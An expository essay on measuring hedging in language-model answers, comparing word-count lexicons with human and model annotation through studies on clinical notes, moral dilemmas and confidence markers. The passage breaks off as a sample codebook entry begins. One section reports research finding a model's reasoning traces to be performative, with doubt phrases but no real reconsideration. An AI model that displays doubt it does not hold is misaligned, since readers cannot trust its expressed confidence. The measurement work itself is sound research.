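# Word counts and human annotation as measures of how language models answer

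## What it means to measure an abstract property of a text

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a written request. Researchers grade much of that text for correctness, but they also study how often a model qualifies its claims, how much it explains beyond what the user needs, and how readily it declines to answer. These properties have no natural unit, and researchers measure them in two main ways. They either write a program that counts surface features, such as particular words or the length of the reply, or have people label the text according to written instructions.

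Suppose we want to know whether model A hedges more than model B. Hedging, roughly, means using wording that limits one's commitment to a claim. A user asks both models whether seed oils cause inflammation. Model A answers, "Seed oils might cause inflammation and could possibly harm the heart." Model B answers, "Trials typically find no effect, although most were short and some researchers read them differently."

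Which model hedges more depends on what counts as a hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words from a short list that mark doubt about a proposition, including "might", "could", "possibly" and "unclear". By this count, model A hedges three times and model B not at all. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) also counts words that limit how often something holds, so model B has one hedge, "typically". *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a five-point scale that covers opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. Model B mentions an opposing reading and the caveat that the trials were short, so a rater might well score it above model A.

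### Constructs and proxies

Social scientists call a property like hedging a construct, an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea with socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. These observable signs are called indicators. The rules that turn a construct into something a person or program can count or label are its operationalisation.

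The simplest way to operationalise a construct is to measure one observable thing in its place, called a proxy. Income is a reasonable proxy for socioeconomic status, but it would understate the status of an artist with great wealth and a low income.

Proxies can also fail for some groups more than for others. Jacobs and Wallach describe US healthcare models that select patients for extra care, using the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had very different costs from white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model they made up only 18% of the patients selected. More accurate cost records would not have solved the problem, which came from using costs to stand for needs. A count of hedge words is likewise a proxy for hedging. If two models express doubt in different ways, an accurate count of "might" can still favour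 one of them.

### From concept to number in four levels

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) set out four levels that lead from an idea to a number, using disputes over how to measure democracy as a running example. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem and adapted the scheme to it. Their levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements.

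The background concept is everything people mean by a word. Hedging has many meanings, some of which conflict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores hedging as a good quality in conversation, a signal that the speaker recognises there may be more to the story. *Jagged Judges* reserves the top of its scale for a response so full of qualifications that a reader struggles to find its position. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) draws on linguistic work about people who hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status. For example, an employee who tells a manager "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that the manager misunderstood it.

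A systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range, with an account of what in the text would reveal it. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They start with a broad definition about threats to people's security or dignity, then narrow it to particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in an output, and the sum of the indicators gives the amount of demeaning text.

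A researcher might define a hedge as any wording that lowers a response's commitment to one of its own factual claims, and measure hedging as the share of factual claims with such wording. This definition excludes politeness and other people's opposing views. Under it, model A hedges both of its claims about seed oils. But one-line definitions tend to leave gaps, and someone still has to decide whether "typically" in model B's response lowers the commitment or only reports how the trials came out.

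The measurement instrument is the procedure used to take the measurement. It could be a lexicon (a fixed list of words) with a program that counts them, a codebook (written definitions, rules and examples) with trained annotators, or an LLM judge (a language model that labels outputs in place of a person). The instrument also includes the rule for combining results, which specifies, for example, whether to divide the number of hedge words by text length or how to merge the labels of two annotators who disagree. Several instruments can measure the same systematised concept, and it makes sense to ask which one measures it better only when they do.

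Researchers get measurements by applying the instrument to actual outputs, and they must also choose which outputs to measure. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use of a system from adversarial use, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and point out that the choice changes what the measurements mean. For example, model A might hedge more than another model on medical questions but not on recipes.

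Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they are arguing about. Whether polite softening should count as hedging is a conceptual dispute, and a doctor or a teacher can join it without reading any code. A dispute over whether the program overlooked "not necessarily" is operational. Adcock and Collier stress that researchers also go back to repair the instrument, and sometimes the definition, when the scores look odd.

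Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often going directly from a background concept to an instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, begin with general definitions and then rely on crowdworkers. These workers had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is, for example when deciding whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. The lack of a precise definition also makes any later check on the instrument unreliable. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, note that a researcher who tests a measure against a concept with several meanings may reach a different conclusion for each meaning.

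*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses an automated auditor to look for subjects on which a model is overconfident. A program scores each response 1.0 if it contains no hedging markers and 0.0 if it contains any. The program checks only for certain words, whereas overconfidence means sounding surer than the evidence warrants. Asking about contested subjects, as the auditor does, helps, but a reply that sets out three rival explanations of the Bronze Age collapse in flat declarative sentences could still score the same 1.0 as a reply that asserts one of them as fact.

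*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning people dispute. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Even a benchmark with a good definition may not meet the standard of Wallach and colleagues, who also want the link between the property and observable features of the text spelled out.

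### Two kinds of error

Even with a settled definition, measurements go wrong, and they do so in two ways. Jacobs and Wallach begin with a ruler. Each reading of a person's height equals the true height plus some error. Splitting the error into two parts gives

*x* = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *x* is the reading, *t* the true value, *b* an error that repeats every time, and *e* an error that changes from one reading to the next with no preferred direction. The repeating part is systematic error, or bias. The changing part is random error. Over many readings the random errors cancel and the average settles at *t* + *b*. More data therefore shrinks random error and leaves bias exactly where it was.

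Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and random error lowers it. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teachers do not change that fast, so the scores can hardly have measured his teaching. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusions drawn from it about the construct. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that counts the letter "e" always returns the same number for the same text, but that number does not measure hedging.

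Whether a measure can be valid without being reliable depends on how "valid" is defined. Adcock and Collier report that some methodologists tie validity to bias alone, so erratic scores still count as valid if they are right on average, while others don't call a measure valid if it has a lot of random error. The distinction matters for annotation because readers who disagree about single responses may still give an accurate average over a thousand of them.

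For comparisons between models, the size of the bias matters less than whether both models share it. An equal bias cancels when one model's average is subtracted from the other's, but an unequal bias, called differential error, distorts the difference. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height but men do so more often and by more, so their profiles exaggerate the height gap between the sexes. The same problem would arise if two models each hedged 10 times per 1,000 words, but model A preferred single words, of which a lexicon catches 9 in 10, and model B preferred whole clauses, of which it catches 5 in 10. Model A would then appear to hedge nearly twice as often as model B. Counting more output would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

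### Evidence that a measure is valid

Hedging has no directly observable true value, so researchers can't settle a disagreement about it with a better instrument, as they could with height. They have to build a case from different kinds of evidence. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and they recommend treating the checks as evidence about a single validity instead of as separate validities. A reader who knows six kinds of evidence can follow most arguments about hedging.

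| Kind of evidence | What researchers check | A question about hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure and its results look plausible | Do cautious medical answers score higher than recipes? |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole definition and nothing outside it | Does the measure include doubt that takes up a whole clause? |
| Convergent | Agreement with other measures of the same construct | Do responses with many hedge words also get high hedging scores from trained readers? |
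| Discriminant | Separation from measures of different constructs | Does the score rise just as much with politeness as with doubt? |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast something outside the measure that should go with the construct | Do readers of high-scoring answers come away less sure of the claim? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores | If developers train a model to score lower, does it drop empty qualifiers or useful warnings? |

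Jacobs and Wallach list a seventh type of validity, hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements support what researchers already believe about the construct. It is so similar to predictive validity that some traditions combine the two.

A measure has a content problem when it omits part of the concept or includes things that don't belong to it. As an example of omission, Adcock and Collier cite scholars who defined democracy by universal suffrage but scored countries on male suffrage only. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes its own word count as an upper limit on real hedging, because "may" can also give permission and "could" can also describe an ability.

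Convergent evidence is easy to overrate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two crime-risk scores will probably agree if both use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and the agreement will hide their shared error. Two hedge lexicons that share most of their words would agree for the same reason. Adcock and Collier add that agreement can be too close. If researchers introduce a new measure because the old one misses something, and the two match almost perfectly, the new measure has probably missed it too.

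### Counts and annotations

A surface count is a number that a program computes from the text alone by a fixed rule. It costs almost nothing to run on a million responses, the same text always gets the same number, and anyone can read the rule and see what it includes. (The model may write a different answer tomorrow, but that is variation in the model, not in the count.)

A human label is the category or score that a person assigns by following a codebook. Labels are slow to collect, and careful people disagree about them. Wallach and colleagues describe how researchers choose annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators, and run pilot studies to find ambiguities. But trained annotators know that "might" in "the might of the Roman army" is a noun, and they notice when the last paragraph of a response contradicts the first.

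Word counts depend on human judgment, as labels do. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) argue in *Validating LLMs in social science* that dictionaries, human coding and language models all require someone to interpret the concept being measured. For example, someone who leaves "typically" off a word list has made a decision about what counts as hedging, and readers of the final percentages can't see that decision unless the list is published with them.

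Human labels are also measurements, with their own random error and bias, so they should not be treated as the truth against which every other measure is graded. Desai and colleagues examined 27 papers from leading social science journals that used language models as measuring instruments. Most of the papers checked the model's output against some accepted set of labels, usually human ones. Yet several did not report how well the human annotators agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. Even high agreement would not show that the labels were correct. If annotators follow a codebook that counts only "might" and "could" as hedges, they will agree almost perfectly but miss every other hedge, just as a lexicon of those two words would.

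When a count and a set of labels give conflicting results for models A and B, researchers have to check the definitions first. If both measure the same systematised concept, at least one is wrong. But if the count covers only words of doubt while the codebook also covers opposing arguments, both may be accurate, because they measure different concepts.

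## Counting hedge words

To count hedge words with a program, researchers have to choose the terms, decide what counts as a match, handle negation, weight the terms, divide by text length and combine the scores of many texts. They have made these choices in quite different ways, and any one of them can change which of two models appears to hedge more.

### Choosing terms and matching them

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how confidently four language models explained their verdicts on 2,939 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Its lexicon has 12 hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and seven confidence markers, such as "clearly" and "definitely". The score is the number of confidence markers minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. An explanation with three of each therefore scores zero, the same as an explanation with none.

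The researchers also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but dropped all three after reading 200 random occurrences in the models' explanations and finding no hedges. About two-thirds were moral judgments ("Your reaction is reasonable"), and the rest excused a feeling ("It's reasonable to feel upset").

Dropping the three words mattered because the effects in the study are small. The largest came from rewriting the dilemmas in the third person, which shifted the explanations towards confidence by 0.082 markers per 100 words, or roughly one marker in every 13 explanations. The dropped words each appeared between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words. False hits would cancel out in the comparison if their rate stayed the same. But if the rewriting had changed the use of the most common word by a fifth, the change in false hits would have been as large as the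 effect.

The list also leaves out "however" and "although", on the grounds that they organise a text and don't express doubt. Someone who defines hedging to include opposing arguments would include them.

The program matches whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe". The exceptions are "seem" and "appear", which match any word that begins with them, including "seems" and "appeared". They also match "appearance", so the program would count a hedge in "he mocked her appearance". It ignores capitalization, so it would also count one in "the show opens in May".

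Under the negation rule, the program discards a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word occurs among the three words before it, so "not clearly" no longer counts as a mark of confidence.

### Two short answers

Here are two invented answers of 12 words each. A driver asks about parking and a model replies, "You may park here on Sundays. The sign could not be clearer." A traveller asks about the last bus and a model replies, "I have not checked this year's timetable, so ring the station first."

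The first answer expresses no doubt. It gives permission and then insists that the sign is clear. The second is cautious, since the model admits that it hasn't checked and sends the traveller to someone who knows. Yet under the matching rules above, the first answer has two hedges ("may" and "could") and the second has none. (The researchers discard explanations of fewer than 20 words, so they would not have scored either answer. The pair only illustrates the matching.)

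The negation rule misses "could not", because the three words before "could" are "Sundays", "The" and "sign". In ordinary English statements, "not" comes after "may", "might" and "could", so a filter that checks only the preceding words misses it. The filter can also discard a real hedge, such as "perhaps" in "He did not call, perhaps because he forgot", where "not" is one of the three preceding words.

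Checking for negation after a hedge word as well as before it would fix the parking answer but create other errors. For example, the filter would remove the hedge in "the pump might not work", which does express doubt. The rule also matches "could" only as a whole word, so it counts a hedge in "the sign could not be clearer" but not in "the sign couldn't be clearer". A model that uses contractions would therefore get a lower hedging score for the same sentence.

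### Giving terms weights

Some counters treat an "unclear" as stronger than a "usually". Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to explain decisions about fictional people in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal cases. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except for a detail that indicated the person's demographic group, usually a name. To see whether the models hedged more for some groups than for others, Veldanda introduced the Hedging Density Score:

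HDS = (3 × *a* + 2 × *b* + *c*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words in the explanation, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of matches from three lists. Terms such as "uncertain", "arguably" and "cannot determine" have weight 3, "might", "could" and "it seems" have weight 2, and "may", "often" and "typically" have weight 1. The parking answer has one "may" and one "could", so its score is (2 + 1) / 12 = 0.25. The timetable answer scores 0.

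The weights imply that one "uncertain" expresses as much doubt as three uses of "may". Researchers could test this by asking people how doubtful each phrase sounds, but Veldanda used only automatic measures and lists the lack of human validation as a limitation. Taken literally, the formula also counts overlapping phrases separately, so "It seems to work" gets four points for a single hedge because it contains both "it seems" and "seems to".

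The word "insufficient", which has the highest weight, is a more serious problem. It expresses doubt in a scientific summary ("the evidence is insufficient"), but in a credit decision, "her income is insufficient" states why the bank refused her credit. That sentence scores 3 / 4 = 0.75, three times as much as the parking answer. Many of Veldanda's prompts asked models to justify a rejection, and such sentences are likely to be common in the answers to those prompts. Reading a sample of matches, as the researchers did with "reasonable", would show how common they are.

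### Dividing by length

Longer texts have more room for hedges, so most counters divide the number of hedges by the number of words. This makes scores for very short texts erratic. One "may" gives an HDS of 0.1 in a 10-word explanation and 0.01 in a 100-word one. In Veldanda's study, the model Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than 10 words about one person in a pair and several paragraphs about the other. It also had the largest hedging gaps, which may come partly from these differences in length. A minimum length, such as the 20 words in the moral-dilemma study, guards against this.

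Across all 400 pairs, the average gap in HDS was 0.0096, equivalent to one extra "could" every 208 words. Veldanda reports this as a large and highly significant effect, but the calculation makes such a result hard to avoid. The gap is an absolute difference, so it cannot be negative. The significance test checks whether the gap is typically above zero, so almost any score that varies between responses would pass.

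The effect size has the same problem. It is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. Veldanda counts 0.8 or more as large, and the value for hedging was 0.81. If the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, with no bias towards either group, the same calculation would give about 1.3. A better test would compare the gap between two people from different groups with the gap between two people from the same group who have different names. Veldanda reports the direction of the gaps for five measures but not for hedging, so the results don't show which groups received more hedged explanations.

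Doctors' notes are a clearer example of how much the denominator matters. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns a doctor-patient conversation into a draft note, which the doctor then edits. They compared drafts with final versions in 62,811 note sections. In the passages doctors rewrote, the number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, and the researchers concluded that doctors tend to add hedging.

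The rewritten passages also got longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. (The averages are low because they include the many sections with no rewritten text.) Hedges rose by 49% and words by 43%, so the number of hedges per 100 words barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0.

Whether to use the total or the rate depends on the question. When a doctor changes "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection", the added hedge also lengthens the text, so dividing by length partly hides a real edit. A hospital that wants to know how many qualifications its patients will read should use the total. Someone who wants to know whether doctors write more tentatively than the software should use the rate or, better, the share of diagnoses with a qualifier.

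Researchers also have to combine the scores from many texts into a single figure. Suppose a model writes one answer of 10 words and another of 190 words, each with one hedge. Averaging the two rates gives 5.3 hedges per 100 words, while dividing the total hedges by the total words gives 1.0. The results differ because averaging gives each answer equal weight, while the second method gives longer answers more weight. Researchers can instead report the share of answers with at least one hedge, but that share tends to rise with answer length even if the model's style stays the same.

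### A lexicon of 536 clinical terms

Zhou and colleagues built a much larger lexicon than the other two studies did. They merged two earlier lists, removed duplicates and had three reviewers label each of the remaining 536 terms. By majority vote, the reviewers labelled 386 terms as shifting a statement towards uncertainty ("likely", "maybe"), 46 as shifting it towards certainty ("definitely", "always") and 104 as neutral ("conclusion", "atypical").

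The reviewers' agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more labellers in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable, but the reviewers were labelling terms on a list, so the value doesn't show how often those terms work as hedges in actual notes. Checking that would require reading matches in context.

Hedge-word counts can be a poor measure of uncertainty. The researchers listed the 10 most common swaps of one hedging term for another, and eight involve "or" or "if". These words can mark doubt, as in "viral or bacterial", but in "take with food or milk" the "or" only offers a choice. Counts can also miss a real change. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", makes a diagnosis less certain, but the score stays the same if both words are labelled as uncertain.

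The lexicon could also bias the results. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,440 sections became more uncertain after editing and 2,516 became more certain. But the lexicon has 386 terms for uncertainty and 46 for certainty, so adding almost any text is more likely to add an uncertain term than a certain one, and the doctors' edits did add text. The doctors may well have been more cautious than the software, which would fit earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine". Comparing passages of equal length would be a stronger test.

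### Where the matches go wrong

A hedge counter makes five kinds of errors. The examples below are invented, and the counts follow the moral-dilemma study's matching rules.

| Source of error | Example | Hedges counted | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several senses of a word | "The show opens in May." | 1 | None |
| Caution without a cue word | "I only have last year's prices." | 0 | The prices may be out of date |
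| Politeness | "You might want to fix the spelling in line 3." | 1 | None |
| Stock disclaimer | "This is general information and may not suit everyone." | 1 | The same after every answer |
| Hedge on a side remark | "Never take these pills together. The chemist may be open until eight." | 1 | Only about the opening hours |

False matches lower a counter's precision, the share of its matches that are real hedges. Missed hedges lower its recall, the share of real hedges that it finds. A longer list of hedge words usually improves recall but lowers precision.

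Some of these errors are easy to reduce. A program can skip a capitalised "May" in the middle of a sentence, and it can delete any sentence that recurs word for word across hundreds of answers before counting. Caution that the list misses is much harder to detect. Adding "checked" to the list would catch the timetable answer, but it would also flag "I have checked the timetable". Adding "have not checked" instead would avoid that error but still miss "I'm going from memory here". Recognising politeness and side remarks requires knowing why the writer included a phrase and what the user wanted to know, and a word list includes neither.

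Language researchers started building detectors that use context long before chatbots became popular. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, research teams competed to build programs that could find hedges and mark their scope, the part of the sentence that each hedge applies to. (The task's materials also supplied one of the two lists that Zhou and colleagues merged.) Such a program could link "may" in the last example to the chemist's opening hours, but someone would still have to decide whether those hours matter to the answer.

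In later work on speech, human coders marked the hedges in the Roadrunner corpus, a set of stories people told from memory about Road Runner cartoons. Spoken hedges are hard to count with a fixed list because many of them have other uses. For example, "kind of" is a hedge in "he kind of fell" but not in "a kind of bird".

### A hedging factor that came from a duplicated column

Errors can also arise after the counting. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, studied 16,447 messages in which people asked chatbots for advice, to find out whether the phrasing of such requests varies along a few underlying dimensions. A language model listed the hedges in each message, along with features such as named products and stated requirements, and the researchers ran a factor analysis on the resulting numbers. This method finds groups of measurements that rise and fall together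 and treats each group as a sign of a hidden factor.

An early version of the analysis found seven factors, including one for hedging, and a group of "hedge-heavy" messages. The researchers then discovered that two columns in their data held the same measure, the number of hedges divided by message length. Two steps of their program had each calculated it, under different names. The identical columns were perfectly correlated, so the method had produced a factor for them.

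When the researchers removed the copy, the hedging factor and the hedge-heavy group both disappeared, and six factors remained. Hedging had almost no connection with any of the six. Its loadings, which measure the strength of those connections, never exceeded 0.10 in size, and the researchers treat a feature as defining a factor only if its loading is at least 0.3.

The duplicate had also made the results look more reliable. The researchers redrew their sample many times and checked whether the same groups of messages reappeared, using an index on which 1 means identical groups. The index was 0.78 with the duplicate and 0.55 without it, so judging the two versions by stability alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

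Baek and colleagues now remove any column that correlates with another above 0.9999. This removes exact copies but not closely related measures. A researcher who enters hedges per 100 words, hedges per sentence and the share of hedged sentences could still end up with a "hedging factor", because all three are calculated from the same hedge-word matches. Testing whether hedging is a separate dimension requires measures obtained independently, such as a hedge-word count and ratings from human readers.

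### Genuine and performed doubt

Counting hedge words doesn't distinguish a writer who reconsiders a question from one who adds "maybe" after making up their mind. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tried to separate the two using 9,831 reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their final answer. A language model judged whether each trace included a re-examination of its conclusion. It rated the re-examination strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict, and weak if it was only surface hedging.

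The word counts and the judgments gave different results. Of the three models studied, QwQ-32B hedged most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but only 14.0% of its traces contained a strong re-examination, compared with 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers read QwQ-32B's traces, they found that it kept going back over the alternatives with phrases like "but wait" without settling on a consistent view, and they described its reasoning as performative.

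Two people who labelled 100 traces independently agreed well on the split between strong and weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa). A language model labelled the full set, and its labels matched people's less closely. The main text gives a kappa of 0.66 for this comparison, while the appendix gives 0.58, based on 74 traces. The share of traces with any re-examination also differs, at 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain why.

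Random labelling mistakes probably don't explain the gap between 14% and 50%. A judge that responded differently to the two models' writing styles could produce it, and the published agreement figures don't show whether this happened because they combine all three models. The labels also describe how a passage reads rather than what effect it had. Researchers could test whether a "but wait" had any influence by deleting the passage, letting the model continue from there and checking whether the verdict changes.

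There is some evidence that re-examination may reflect real doubt. The researchers gave the models each dilemma in three prompt formats. Where the models re-examined their conclusions in all three, the verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never did. Re-examination therefore seems to occur on the harder dilemmas, as one would expect if the doubt were real. But a model that had only learned to write doubtful phrases whenever a question looks difficult could produce much the same figures.

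### Do people hedge more than models?

Word counts have produced opposite results on whether language models hedge more than people. Human persuaders hedged about 40% more than models in one comparison, but models hedged more than human therapists in another.

Both results could be true, since models might hedge less than persuaders and more than therapists. A persuader may win over a sceptical listener by saying "I could be wrong, but". A therapist spends much of a session asking questions, which contain few claims to hedge. A model in the therapist's place might instead give hedged advice, such as "you might try keeping a diary".

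The lexicon could also explain part of the difference if people and models express doubt in different words. Neither the moral-dilemma list nor Veldanda's includes "I think" or "it sounds like". Both would miss a therapist's tentative "it sounds like you felt ignored", while a model's "perhaps you felt ignored" would be counted.

Whether hedges are counted per word or per message could by itself reverse a result. Suppose people write 500-word messages with 7 hedges each, and models write 1,000-word messages with 10. People then hedge 40% more than models per 100 words (1.4 against 1.0), but models hedge 43% more than people per message (10 against 7).

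So the two findings don't support a general claim that people hedge more or less than models. Testing such a claim would require giving people and models the same task and scoring both with several word lists and both denominators. If the ranking stayed the same across lists and denominators, human labels on a sample of the answers could show whether the lists find the same share of people's hedges as of models'.

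### What counters do well

Counting hedge words takes so little work that it can cover a whole collection of texts. Doctors in the clinical study inserted new text containing 77,981 hedge matches, far more than a team of annotators could reasonably label one by one. Counting every text eliminates sampling error for that collection and finds rare phrases that a sample of a few hundred notes might miss.

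A word list is also more repeatable than a language model. Baek and colleagues had their model list the hedges in 80 messages twice, on the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the two sets of counts correlated at 0.913, where a word list would have given 1. Exact repeatability is useful for tracking a model over several years, because any change in the score must come from the texts. (It could still come from a change in topic or length and not in the model's willingness to commit itself.)

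A published word list is also easy to correct. A reader who objects to "insufficient" in the Hedging Density Score can remove it and rerun the count in a few minutes. It is much harder to find out why a human annotator or a language model gave a response 4 out of 5 for hedging.

A word count is a valid measure when the question is about wording and the counter's matching rules are sound. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a model follows a style guide that bans "arguably", a developer may want to know whether an update made a model write "might" more often, and a hospital may want to find every note containing "cannot rule out". A word count can measure how confident an answer sounds to readers only after someone has compared the counts with readers' judgments.

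## Labelling hedging with a codebook and human annotators

People reading an answer in context can tell that "may" in "you may park here" gives permission. "You may have misread the question" is harder to interpret, because it could express doubt, tact or both. A codebook sets out rules for such cases in advance, so that different annotators label them the same way. To make one, researchers define the concept, choose what to label and on what scale, write rules for what counts, test them on a small sample and revise them. They then have people label the outputs independently and resolve the remaining disagreements.

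### Three things called hedging

Researchers use "hedging" to refer to the hedge words in a text, the confidence a reader perceives in it, or the model's own confidence. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Peru 10 times, and it replies "It's probably Lima" every time. Each reply has one hedge word, and a reader might take it to mean that the model is 70% sure. But the model always gives the same answer, which suggests that its confidence is high.

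Even the first of these, the words used, depends on the word list. The list in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) has 70 phrases, including "relatively" and "somewhat", which make a statement less exact but not necessarily less certain.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how confident 10,000 sentences sound to readers. They had four language models answer 200 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, scored the confidence of each sentence from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence.

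Some workers ignored the instructions, for example by giving 100 to sentences that refused to answer, which they were supposed to score 0. The researchers therefore took the workers who had scored refusals correctly and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores at each of the five levels. They then discarded every score more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level, which left only 12,762 scores. The final dataset contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three scores, each with its average score.

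This filter removes honest disagreement as well as careless scores, because the permitted range depends on how much confidence the model was told to express. If a model wrote a sentence meant to show low confidence but most readers found it quite confident, the filter would discard their scores and probably the sentence too. The remaining sentences are mostly ones that readers understood as intended. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their averages also hide differences between readers, since 30% and 70% are both reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple".

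The researchers next trained a small language model to predict the average score from the sentence. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when they asked GPT-5 for a score, though the small model had the advantage of learning from other sentences in the same survey. They used it to check whether models sound more confident when they are right. Given only the SimpleQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4 sounded more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one 62% of the time, where 50% would be chance. This rose to 82% when the researchers told it to hedge if unsure. The same instruction raised GPT-5's figure only from 50% to 53%.

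Perceived confidence also depends on the language of the answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up. They were more likely to rely on an answer that expressed uncertainty when they read it in Japanese than in English. A score collected from English speakers may therefore be wrong for a sentence's Japanese translation.

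### Does a model's "probably" match its own confidence?

A model could use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. This would mislead people, but anyone who knew how the model used the word could still infer its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models consistently use such words at the same level of confidence.

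They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question again several times. A language model then checked how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If *c* of *K* new answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 1 − *c*/*K*, so two contradictions in 10 answers give 0.8. The marker internal confidence of a phrase such as "I think" is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it.

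Liu and Cohan calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence, and treated the absence of one as a separate marker. They then used seven metrics to check whether each phrase kept its meaning.

| What the metric measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a phrase's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same set | 0.08 to 0.16 |
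| The same error on a different set of questions | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| How much a phrase's value varies between sets, relative to its mean | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| How much values vary between phrases within a set, relative to their mean | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Whether phrases keep the same order from one set to another (1 = same order) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between phrases' values and the model's accuracy across sets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
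| Correlation between phrases' values and how well the wording, as people read it, matches the model's confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The phrases kept their values fairly well within one set of questions but less well across sets. Their values were also close together, so a model's "probably" and "possibly" often indicated about the same confidence. The order of the phrases looked stable for most models, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the order correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, but for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B it hardly changed.

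How often a model repeats an answer is only a proxy for its confidence. A model will repeat itself more on a setting that reduces randomness, and Liu and Cohan leave the effect of that setting to future work. Their results still show why researchers should not treat hedging words as a measure of a model's confidence. Annotators can label the words in a response and judge how confident it sounds, but nobody can tell from a single response how often the model would have answered differently.

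### Choosing a unit and a scale

Annotators can label words, sentences or whole responses. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task on finding hedges, annotators marked words that signalled uncertainty in context. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) explains that a sentence with at least one marked cue counted as uncertain. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023), two annotators labelled each whole turn by an automated tutor as hedged or not, and could read the four previous turns. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* scores hedging from 0 to 4.

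As with word counts, which of two models appears to hedge more can depend on whether researchers compare the number of hedged sentences, the share of sentences with a hedge or the share of responses with one. When annotators label short spans of text, they also need to agree on where each hedge begins and ends, since one annotator may mark a single hedge in "it might possibly rain" and another may mark two.

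A yes-or-no label is simple, but Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) object in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that it groups very different degrees of doubt together. For example, "it's very likely Paris" and "I'd only be guessing, but Paris" would get the same label. Yona et al. instead score how decisive an answer sounds on a numerical scale.

A scale with more levels gives annotators more distinctions to disagree about. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty. The annotators tended to agree on the weak ones and disagreed most about whether an expression was moderate or strong.

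In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), annotators first decided whether a behaviour was present and, only if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4. If two annotators differ, the researchers can then see whether one missed the behaviour or both noticed it but rated its strength differently.

### A codebook entry for hedging

The following invented entry is for annotators who label doubt in a model's answers.

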